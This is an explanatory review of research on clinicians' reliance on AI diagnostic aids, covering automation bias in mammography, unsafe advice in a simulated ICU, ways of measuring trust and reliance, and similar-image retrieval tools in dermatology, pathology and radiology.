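An average over all cancers can hide what happens with the few the software misses. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately included many such cases. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in 14 cases without cancer.

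For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations with AI, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected lesions. But the drop in fixations amounts to less than one over a 25-second reading, which seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity on its own. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it, which counting fixations wouldn't detect.

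The readers handled false marks better, with specificity on healthy cases that had a false mark rising from 21% to 39% with AI. This is possibly because the software displayed every region scoring at least 10 out of 100, so some false marks were on regions that were only mildly suspicious. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a healthy woman's mammogram had marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Some of the improvement could also come from reading the same cases a second time.

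A hospital can't assume that radiologists using the software will catch the cancers it misses as often as they would have without it. The software could still do more good than harm overall. If it missed one cancer in ten, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers would lower total sensitivity by about 3 points, and better detection of the other nine could outweigh that.

Marks can also make readers search more. In the chest X-ray pilot, three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes around suspicious areas. Matsumoto and colleagues placed the boxes themselves to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the readers these figures. With the boxes, readers looked at the 96 correctly marked lesions 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer looking at them. Coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points, whereas it fell with the mammograms, and reading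 took 4.9 seconds longer.

Readers who know that the software is wrong fairly often may check more of the image. But all three readers saw the boxes in the first session and read without them in the second, so they may simply have been quicker the second time.

The averages also hide a large difference between the readers. On 12 X-rays that showed a lesion but had no boxes, one radiologist got 8 right without the software and only 2 with it. The other two did slightly better with it. The radiologist who did worse was also the fastest and viewed the smallest share of the lungs. This would be expected of someone who relies heavily on the boxes, but 12 images and three readers are far too few to establish a link.

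### Unsafe advice in intensive care

Clinicians might be protected from bad advice if they examine the AI's explanation when the advice looks wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested this in a simulated intensive care unit (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 2024). *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from the same experiment.

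Each of 38 physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physician examined a mannequin, a monitor and a chart, then chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Only then did a large screen display the AI's recommended doses with four explanations:

- how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives
- how changing the dose would affect the predicted risk of death
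- the five pieces of patient data that mattered most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

The physicians could then change their doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, which were dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. Eye-tracking glasses gave usable recordings for 19 of the physicians.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues also report 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe.

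Clinicians' fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether this difference was real. Nagendran and colleagues say the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation itself, which may be too strong. If those averages are for a single explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations.

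The researchers also found no strong relationship between a physician's number of fixations and how far their dose moved towards the AI's, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice.

The clinicians may not have needed the explanations to recognise an extreme recommendation, because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose to compare it with. They might have consulted the explanations if the error had been subtler, but these would have been little help, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that explanations protect clinicians from bad advice, but it wasn't a fair test of good explanations.

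### What gaze adds to a questionnaire

The intensive care physicians rated the explanations as useful overall, with an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their rating of each explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4, yet looked at them about six times as much as the size of that part of the display would predict, the highest ratio of the four explanations. The past cases contained a lot of text, so they may have taken longer to read.

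Eye tracking can also show when clinicians rely on the software without noticing it. A radiologist who searches less of a breast image because the software gave it a low score may honestly report having checked all of it, but an eye tracker records the parts they skipped.

It's much harder to tell from gaze what a clinician was thinking. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for 6 of the 24 images. Half the participants could open a card listing the region to check and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung.

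When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card available switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per image, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds versus 4.3). These increases are what one would hope for from a useful explanation, but they aren't surprising, because the card told people to look at the X-ray.

With the card, participants rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% without it. The difference is about nine decisions out of 168, and Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved diagnosis. They also note that frequent switching can reflect uncertainty or a demanding display as well as checking. Even with the card, participants accepted more than four in ten wrong recommendations, so many of them probably looked back at the X-ray without seeing that the software was wrong.

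## Measuring trust and reliance

When researchers report that a visual aid builds trust, they may mean that clinicians gave the software better ratings, felt surer of their own diagnoses or followed its advice more often. An aid can change any of these without changing the others.

| What researchers measure | Question | Common method |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does the clinician expect the software to help? | Agreement with statements such as "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 |
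| Perceived usefulness | Does the clinician think the aid helped? | Agreement with statements such as "I found the explanations helpful" |
| Confidence | How sure is the clinician of their own answer? | A rating after each case |
| Reliance | Does the advice change the answer? | Comparison of answers before and after the advice |
| Accuracy | Is the answer right? | Comparison with the confirmed diagnosis or true value |

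### What clinicians say

Many researchers follow Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. That attitude can depend on the patient, which a single question about trust in AI would not show. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of the 57 clinicians surveyed said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care.

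In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust case by case instead. Their 68 participants, mostly nurses, judged 21 short written cases. The researchers combined a three-item trust score for each case with a record of whether the participant accepted the AI's recommendation.

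It is useful to record both ratings and behaviour, because ratings predict behaviour only roughly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which means the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence gave the system lower ratings, perhaps because sceptical people check the evidence more.

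Confidence is hard to interpret. A radiologist may feel surer of a diagnosis because the software agreed with it, or because they have looked at the scan twice.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by how far a person moves towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

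Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound scan that a pregnancy is 200 days along. The software estimates 220, and the sonographer changes the estimate to 213. The sonographer has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the software's estimate, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it exactly. The value is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they went past it.

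The formula gives misleading values when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the sonographer starts at 219 and ends at 222, the weight of advice is 3, although the estimate changed by only three days. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the first estimate and the advice were less than a week apart.

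Weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice deserved to be followed. Nicolson and colleagues judge this by comparing the advice with the person's own first estimate. Reliance is appropriate if the person moves closer to advice that was better than their first estimate, or doesn't move closer to advice that was no better. Moving towards worse advice is over-reliance, and failing to move towards better advice is under-reliance. The sonographer's change from 200 to 213 can therefore be right or wrong, depending on the true age:

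| True age (days) | Error of first estimate | Error of advice | Error of final estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 16 | 4 | 3 | Appropriate reliance |
| 203 | 3 | 17 | 10 | Over-reliance |
| 209 | 9 | 11 | 4 | Over-reliance |

In the last row, the sonographer over-relied and still ended up closer to the truth. This can happen when the true value lies between the two estimates, so that a compromise is closer to it than either. Nicolson and colleagues state that their definition classifies the behaviour, not the improvement. The definition also treats a move of one day the same as complete acceptance, so it's best to report the errors and the weight of advice alongside it.

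### Switching to right and wrong answers

A clinician can't move partway between diagnoses such as "benign" and "malignant", so researchers measure reliance by counting how often clinicians switch diagnoses after seeing advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists answered on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers had made the advice wrong for 5 of the images.

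| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |

The first four rows give two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and higher values are better for both. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after seeing right advice, here 139 of 1,384, or 10%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep despite wrong advice, here 487 of 569, or 86%.

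These dermatologists switched to wrong advice 14% of the time and to right advice only 10% of the time, but this difference may be due to the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted answers in the middle of the scale as wrong, so a small shift from 38 to 45 could turn a right answer into a wrong one, while someone at 30 who should have said "malignant" had to move past 60 to be right. By another measure, weight of advice, the dermatologists relied slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

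Researchers also disagree about which rows to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Ten others used an older definition, under which any wrong final answer after wrong advice is over-reliance and any wrong final answer after right advice is under-reliance. (The remaining two used a scheme that labels all eight rows as beneficial or detrimental.)

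The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion about whether clinicians rely on advice too much or too little. By the older definition, the dermatologists over-relied in 56% of cases with wrong advice and under-relied in 30% of cases with right advice. By the newer one, they over-relied in 14% of the cases it counts and under-relied in 90%. The newer definition seems fairer, because in 543 cases the dermatologists had made the mistake before they saw the wrong advice. But wrong advice may have stopped some of them from reconsidering, and the newer definition doesn't count that as over-reliance.

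Simple agreement is even less informative. The dermatologists and the software were both right or both wrong in 64% of cases before the advice appeared, and in 67% afterwards. The dermatologists had hardly changed their answers, but someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that they relied heavily on the software.

### Study designs and what they confuse

Küper and colleagues showed participants the advice on a case immediately after their first answer. Most studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a similar sequence, which records the first answer needed to calculate reliance. However, a second look can improve an answer even without advice, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. A control group that looked twice without advice would show how much the second look alone changes answers.

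The results also may not apply when the software's output is on screen from the start. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes one study in which clinicians performed better if they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians estimate gestational age from 65 fetal head scans in three sessions at least 24 hours apart, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The intensive care simulation couldn't separate them because it showed its explanations together with the recommended doses.

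All ten clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so by the last session they had more practice at the task and with the model. Any improvement could come from that experience rather than the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been more confident because they were doing the task for the third time. Estimates also vary from day to day. A sonographer who guessed unusually low in the first session will probably guess higher in the next one even without advice, and this can look like movement towards the model.

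A crossover study controls for the effect of practice by having half the readers start with the aid and half without it, then swapping them after a break. A long break helps readers forget the images, but it doesn't erase what they learned. If a radiologist learns from the aid to check an area of the lung they used to neglect, they may keep checking it without the aid, which will then seem less useful than it was.

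Researchers can avoid both memory and carry-over effects by randomly assigning readers to different groups. But clinicians vary so much in skill that small groups may differ by chance.

### Why a study needs wrong advice

A study in which the software is right in every case can detect under-reliance but not over-reliance, because a clinician who follows the software without thinking gets a perfect score.

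A realistic number of errors may not be enough to measure how often wrong advice misleads readers either. If ten radiologists each read 60 scans with software that is wrong 5% of the time, they will see wrong advice in 30 of the 600 readings. A switch to a wrong answer can show up only where the radiologist was right at first. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were right at first in about half the cases with wrong advice, a share that would leave about 15 readings here. Researchers therefore often add errors on purpose, but readers who notice many mistakes may become warier than they would be in a clinic.

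Studies also need to report results for right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, people can raise their overall score by following more of it.

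An aid can improve one kind of reliance while harming the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people corrected more of their mistakes with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than those who got no explanation.

### When more trust helps

Similarly, the dermatologists who trusted the software more corrected more of their mistakes when it was right, but gave up more of their right answers when it was wrong. Küper and colleagues say trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two behaviours. Their test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, so the effects were real but small.

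The software was right for 79% of the images, whereas the dermatologists were right for 65% even with its advice, so they would have done better in this experiment by always following it. They couldn't count on that elsewhere, because software may perform worse at another hospital or on another kind of patient.

In Küper and colleagues' data, the software was right in about 71% of the cases where it disagreed with a clinician and one of them was right. Over 100 such cases, a clinician who followed the software 30% of the time, regardless of whether it was right, would correct about 21 mistakes and make about 9 new ones. If the software were right in only 40 of the 100, the same clinician would correct 12 mistakes and make 18 new ones. Following the software twice as often would double the net gain in the first situation and the net harm in the second. An aid that increases trust is therefore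 useful only if the software is right more often than the clinician when they disagree.

### How few studies measure calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the software is. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 observed behaviour. Only six used calibration metrics, which compare trust or reliance with a standard such as whether the software was right. (Some studies used more than one method.)

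The review also reports that clinicians' trust was appropriately aligned with the AI's competence in 11 of the 57 studies. Only six studies used a calibration metric, so at least five of the 11 must have qualified on other evidence. Higher diagnostic accuracy was one of the qualifying outcomes, but clinicians can achieve it by blindly following good software.

Also, two of the 11 references for the group are literature reviews, although Strong and colleagues' rules allowed only primary research. The better count of studies that measured calibration is six, or about 4% of the 140.

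*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found a similar gap in its 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Thirty-three measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured what clinicians did with the AI's advice, but only five measured all three. Thirteen analysed right and wrong advice separately.

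## Showing similar past cases

Radiologists who are unsure about a scan often look for one like it in a textbook or on a teaching website. Similar-case retrieval automates this search. The clinician submits an image, and the software displays the most similar images from an archive with their diagnoses. Researchers call this content-based image retrieval (CBIR) because the software compares the images themselves instead of the words in their reports.

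Clinicians can judge a retrieved image by looking at it, without knowing about neural networks, so researchers have hoped that similar cases would convince them more than a score alone. The abstract of Dmitriev and colleagues' pancreatic second-reader test gives no accuracy figures, but several retrieval studies report how often clinicians were right. Their results range from no benefit to nearly three times as many correct diagnoses.

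### How the search works

Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, tested a retrieval system for close-up photographs of skin lesions. It has four steps:

1. A neural network trained to diagnose skin lesions processes every image in the archive. The software stores the output of the layer just before the class probabilities. This is the image's feature vector, a list of 2,048 numbers.
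2. The network turns the new image into a feature vector in the same way.
3. The software calculates how similar the new vector is to each stored one.
4. It sorts the archive by similarity and displays the closest images with their diagnoses.

The third step uses cosine similarity. For two feature vectors $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

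In this system the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when both images have the same features in the same proportions, and 0 when they have none in common. Take an invented network with only three features and a new lesion whose vector is (3, 0, 4):

| Stored image | Feature vector | Similarity to the new lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Naevus (a mole) | (4, 0, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Melanoma | (0, 3, 4) | 16/25 = 0.64 |
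| Keratosis (a rough, usually harmless growth) | (0, 4, 3) | 12/25 = 0.48 |

The naevus ranks first because it shares both of the new lesion's features. In a real network, one group of numbers might represent a brown mesh of pigment and another might represent blue patches, but most groups don't correspond to a named feature.

The diagnoses of the closest images can also serve as a prediction. If the 16 nearest neighbours are 9 naevi, 5 melanomas and 2 keratoses, the predicted probabilities are 56%, 31% and 13%. One rule Tschandl and colleagues tested classed a lesion as suspicious if at least a quarter of its neighbours were malignant. The lesion in this example would be suspicious because 5 of its 16 neighbours are melanomas, even though naevi are the largest group. In their largest collection, the rule flagged 87.4% of cancers and correctly cleared 63.9% of harmless lesions.

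Such counts depend heavily on what is in the archive. The smallest of the three collections in the study was 64% naevi, 28% melanomas and 8% keratoses. Sixteen images drawn from it at random would include about ten naevi, four melanomas and one keratosis, which is close to the 9, 5 and 2 in the example. A dermatologist might take those counts as evidence for a naevus, when they mostly reflect how common naevi are in that archive.

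### Neighbours compared with class probabilities

Tschandl and colleagues wanted to know whether counting neighbours loses accuracy compared with the network's own class probabilities. With 16 neighbours, it lost very little:

| Collection | Accuracy, neighbours | Accuracy, class probabilities | AUC for cancer, neighbours | AUC for cancer, class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 888 images, 3 diagnoses | 74.4% | 73.1% | 0.842 | 0.830 |
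| 2,750 images, 3 diagnoses | 75.9% | 70.8% | 0.806 | 0.810 |
| 16,691 images, 8 diagnoses | 62.4% | 64.5% | 0.852 | 0.847 |

With only two neighbours, the AUC fell to between 0.76 and 0.79, although the drop was statistically clear only in the largest collection. Using more than 16 neighbours did not consistently improve accuracy.

Retrieval had a more distinctive advantage with diseases the network had never seen. A network trained on three diagnoses can only answer with one of those three. But if its archive contains eight, it can retrieve images of the other five, provided its features distinguish them. The researchers measured this with mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a method ranks the right images for each diagnosis. One network trained on three diagnoses and tested on eight scored 0.184 when images were ranked by its class probabilities, and 0.368 when they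 were ranked using 32 neighbours from an archive of all eight. A network trained on all eight reached 0.598. Adding cases to the archive is therefore a useful stopgap when a hospital can't retrain its network, but retraining works better.

No clinicians took part in this study. MetaOptima, which funded the work, offers clinicians a visual search tool, which the study did not test. Tschandl and colleagues expected people to do better than a simple count, because a dermatologist could pick the most relevant neighbours and would notice if none of them looked like the new lesion. They suggested that retrieval might help clinicians more than class probabilities would. This idea failed when Tschandl and Argenziano tested it on a large scale with new colleagues two years later.

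### What the network counts as similar

One possible reason for the failure is that a network can measure similarity differently from how a clinician judges it. In the 2018 study, pairs of images with the same diagnosis had an average similarity of 0.667, compared with 0.601 for pairs with different diagnoses, so much of the similarity the network measured had little to do with the disease.

*Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of retrieval in radiology, calls the mismatch between computed features and clinical concepts the "semantic gap". It also points out that similarity depends on the task. A radiologist making a diagnosis wants cases with lesions of the same shape and a confirmed cause, while one checking whether a treatment works wants patients whose tumours changed in the same way. In an emergency, location may matter most. A single similarity score mixes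 these criteria.

Radiologists don't always agree on which scans are similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* (2024), a study of chest CT, one radiologist rated 53.2% of the retrieved scans as similar to the original, and another rated 76.4% as similar.

Two scans can also look alike but show different diseases. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* (2025) reports an average visual similarity rating of 4.37 out of 5 for the lung scans its system retrieved. A separate test checked whether the retrieved patients belonged to the same broad disease group as the original patient. On average, 94% did when the original patient had interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame and scar the lungs, but only 64% did when the patient had something else. The two tests used different scans,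 so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, when a retrieved patient has the wrong kind of disease, a good visual match could make the error more persuasive.

### Letting pathologists choose the similarity

If no single definition of similarity suits every case, the clinician could specify which one they want. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built this into SMILY, a search tool for images of tissue under the microscope. Pathologists had told them that the relevant feature changes from case to case, and even within one case. SMILY offers three ways to refine a search:

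- **Region:** the pathologist crops the image to the part that matters, such as one gland, and the software searches with the crop.
- **Example:** the pathologist marks useful results, and the software searches again with the average of their feature vectors.
- **Concept:** the pathologist moves a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands.

To make a slider, pathologists first label images that show the concept. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the feature vectors of images with and without the concept. The direction at right angles to this boundary, $V_c$, represents "more of the concept". Moving the slider to 0.5 changes the search vector from $q$ to $q + 0.5V_c$, and the software looks for the images nearest to the new vector. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

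Such a shift can change which diagnosis ranks first. Suppose a concept in the three-feature skin example corresponds to the second number, and the user raises it from 0 to 3. The search vector becomes (3, 3, 4). The melanoma's similarity rises to 0.86 while the naevus's falls to 0.82, so the melanoma becomes the closest match even though the patient's lesion hasn't changed.

Cai and colleagues first checked that the tools worked as intended. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a refined search rated how strongly the wanted feature appeared, on a scale from 1 to 7. The sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4. But with the fused-glands slider at its maximum, SMILY sometimes returned harmless connective tissue whose small dots looked like heavily fused glands.

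Twelve pathologists then graded six prostate samples on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three samples and a plain list of similar images for the other three.

| Average rating (1–7) | Plain retrieval | With refinement tools |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 2.6 | 5.8 |
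| "I would continue using it in my practice" | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY, but their accuracy and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two versions. With only 36 readings per version, the study could have missed a moderate improvement or decline. It also compared two kinds of retrieval, so it doesn't show whether either is better than no aid.

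The biggest change was in benevolence, roughly whether the system seems to be on the user's side. This makes sense, because software that responds to corrections feels more cooperative than a fixed list. That is a reason to like the software, but the pathologists' diagnoses give no evidence that SMILY deserved more trust than plain retrieval.

The way the pathologists used the tools is a better argument for them. When a result surprised them, some cropped out the part they suspected of misleading the algorithm and searched again, to find out whether the mistake was theirs or the software's. A static list doesn't allow this. But pathologists also felt reassured when repeated refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they already favoured. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation", and Cai and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias, which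 also arises when people adjust an explanation until it looks right.

### 302 readers and four kinds of support

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) tested the 2018 idea on a large scale, again with skin lesions. The 302 readers came from 41 countries and took part through an online platform designed for phones and tablets. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Readers assigned each image to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four kinds of support.

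| Support | Average time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 s | – |
| The network's class probabilities | 4.6 s | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| The network's probability of malignancy | 5.2 s | No improvement |
| Similar images found by the network | 16.5 s | No improvement |
| How often 511 earlier readers had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 s | Improved |

Retrieval took more than three times as long as class probabilities and gave no gain, although both came from the same network. Readers also lost interest in it, enlarging few of the retrieved thumbnails at first and even fewer as they worked through more cases.

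Tschandl and colleagues explain that clinicians shown similar past cases must work out a diagnosis from the similarities, whereas class probabilities give them one directly. The probability of malignancy was easy to read but didn't fit the task, since a dermatologist can't use it to determine which of several harmless conditions a patient has.

Their display also left out the information that had made retrieval accurate in 2018, which was how many of the nearest neighbours had each diagnosis. It showed the four closest images *from each diagnosis*, 28 in total. For the lesion with 9 naevi, 5 melanomas and 2 keratoses among its 16 nearest neighbours, readers would have seen four images of each, plus four for every other diagnosis, and could not have known that naevi were the most common. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this display but weaker evidence against retrieval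 in general, and Tschandl and colleagues say that another form might help.

### How readers used the probabilities

The network's class probabilities clearly influenced the readers. When readers changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the one the network ranked first, and they switched more often when it had a much higher probability than their original diagnosis. When they kept a diagnosis that the network didn't rank first, it was usually ranked second or third.

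The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 points on cases where they were unsure and nothing where they were confident. However, the researchers inferred confidence from speed rather than asking about it. They counted an answer as confident if it came faster than that reader's average, but a careless answer could also be fast.

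To test the effect of bad advice, the researchers took images that the network had classified correctly and rearranged the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Among 155 readers, the median change in accuracy was +9.5% with the real probabilities and −6.3% with the false ones. Experts lost accuracy too. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the trust readers need in order to benefit from good advice also makes them vulnerable to bad advice. The 2018 researchers had hoped that a dermatologist might notice an error on seeing that the retrieved images looked nothing like the lesion, but this experiment did not test false advice with retrieved images.

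The other tests in the study also used probabilities. Combining them with the votes of a small group of readers gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the network alone and 73.7% for the group alone. In another test, 11 clinicians unknowingly reviewed patients they had seen in person. With the probabilities, they switched from removing a lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about harmless lesions, with no increase in such switches for cancers.

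The network alone also sorted photographs that 93 high-risk patients had taken of their own skin. It flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer and cleared 59.2% of the rest. The sample contained no cases of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, so these results don't show that the network could safely screen for it.

### A heatmap that taught students something

The study's most encouraging result for visual explanation concerned pigmented actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch that the network recognised better than people did. In Grad-CAM heatmaps, the skin around the lesion was unusually bright relative to the lesion when the network predicted this diagnosis (a ratio of 0.48, compared with 0.32 for other diagnoses). The researchers suspected that sun damage was the reason. Ultraviolet light causes these lesions, so the skin around them is always damaged, but doctors tend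 to concentrate on the lesion and miss this.

Just after a 30-minute introduction to the subject, 189 medical students diagnosed 25 images, learned the clue about sun damage, and diagnosed the images again. Correct answers for actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct answers overall from 55.2% to 59.1%. Six of the 25 images showed actinic keratosis, so the gain on those six accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. The students therefore didn't make more mistakes on the other images, as they would have if they had simply started answering "actinic keratosis" more often.

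No control group repeated the test without the clue, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the images twice. But practice would be unlikely to help with one diagnosis and hardly at all with the others. Experts looked for a pattern across thousands of heatmaps, found a medical reason for it and taught the students that reason, so the students never had to interpret a heatmap. This differs from putting a heatmap next to one patient's diagnosis, and it avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what a single bright region means.

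### Rare lesions in the eye socket

Retrieval did better in a study of a harder problem. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues tested it on MRI scans of the orbit (the eye socket) in their 2024 preprint, *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*. Lesions there are rare and have many possible causes, so most radiologists have seen few of them. Of the 36 radiologists in the study, 28 had little or no experience with such scans.

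The radiologist opens the search tool from the normal viewing software while looking at the lesion. The tool then lists conditions from a database of 77 confirmed ones in order of similarity, with example cases. Each radiologist read eight of 48 cases, four with the tool and four without, and half of them used the tool first. With or without it, they could use Google or teaching sites such as Radiopaedia, so the study compared the tool with what radiologists already do when stuck.

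With the tool, 73.6% of diagnoses were accurate enough to lead to the right treatment, compared with 63.2% without it. The p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold. Reading time hardly changed (257 seconds against 260). Fifteen radiologists did better with the tool, 16 did equally well and five did worse.

The 10-point difference in accuracy between having the retrieval tool and not having it is a better estimate of its effect than the figures in the abstract, because the researchers decided who had the tool. The abstract reports larger differences, with 55.9% accuracy using only the usual references, 70.6% using only the tool, and 83.3% using both, but this comparison is unfair because it groups cases by what the radiologists chose to consult. When the tool was unavailable, radiologists diagnosed 43 cases without looking anything up and got about 80% of them right, presumably because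 many were easy. The 55.9% leaves those cases out. When the tool was available, they used it for 92% of cases, including easy ones. The claim that retrieval cut reading time by 29% has the same problem.

### Lung scans

Most other reader studies of retrieval concern interstitial lung disease, which has dozens of forms that look alike on CT. In *AI co-pilot* (Haubold, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), five residents read 50 chest scans without retrieval and again three months later with it. They could name up to three diagnoses per scan and scored the maximum of three points for giving only the correct one. Their average score rose from 17.6 to 32.0 with retrieval. If these are totals for all 50 scans, the maximum was 150, so they still missed most of the points. Reading took 21.9% longer with the tool, but only 7% longer in the second half of the cases, once the residents had got used to it.

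Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) report even larger gains in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*. Three novices working on their own diagnosed 18%, 28% and 44% of 50 scans correctly. Two months later, with retrieval, they reached 84%, 82% and 90%. The retrieval tool included a textbook and let them narrow the results by clinical details, such as whether the patient smoked.

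A smaller study with commercial software had less clear results. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) had two residents read 14 scans without the tool and again six weeks later with it. Correct diagnoses rose from 10 of 28 readings (35.7%) to 13 (46.4%). One resident improved from five to eight, while the other stayed at five. The abstract instead compares 35.7% with 53.6%, but the 53.6% comes from a different set of patients, and the difference was not statistically significant.

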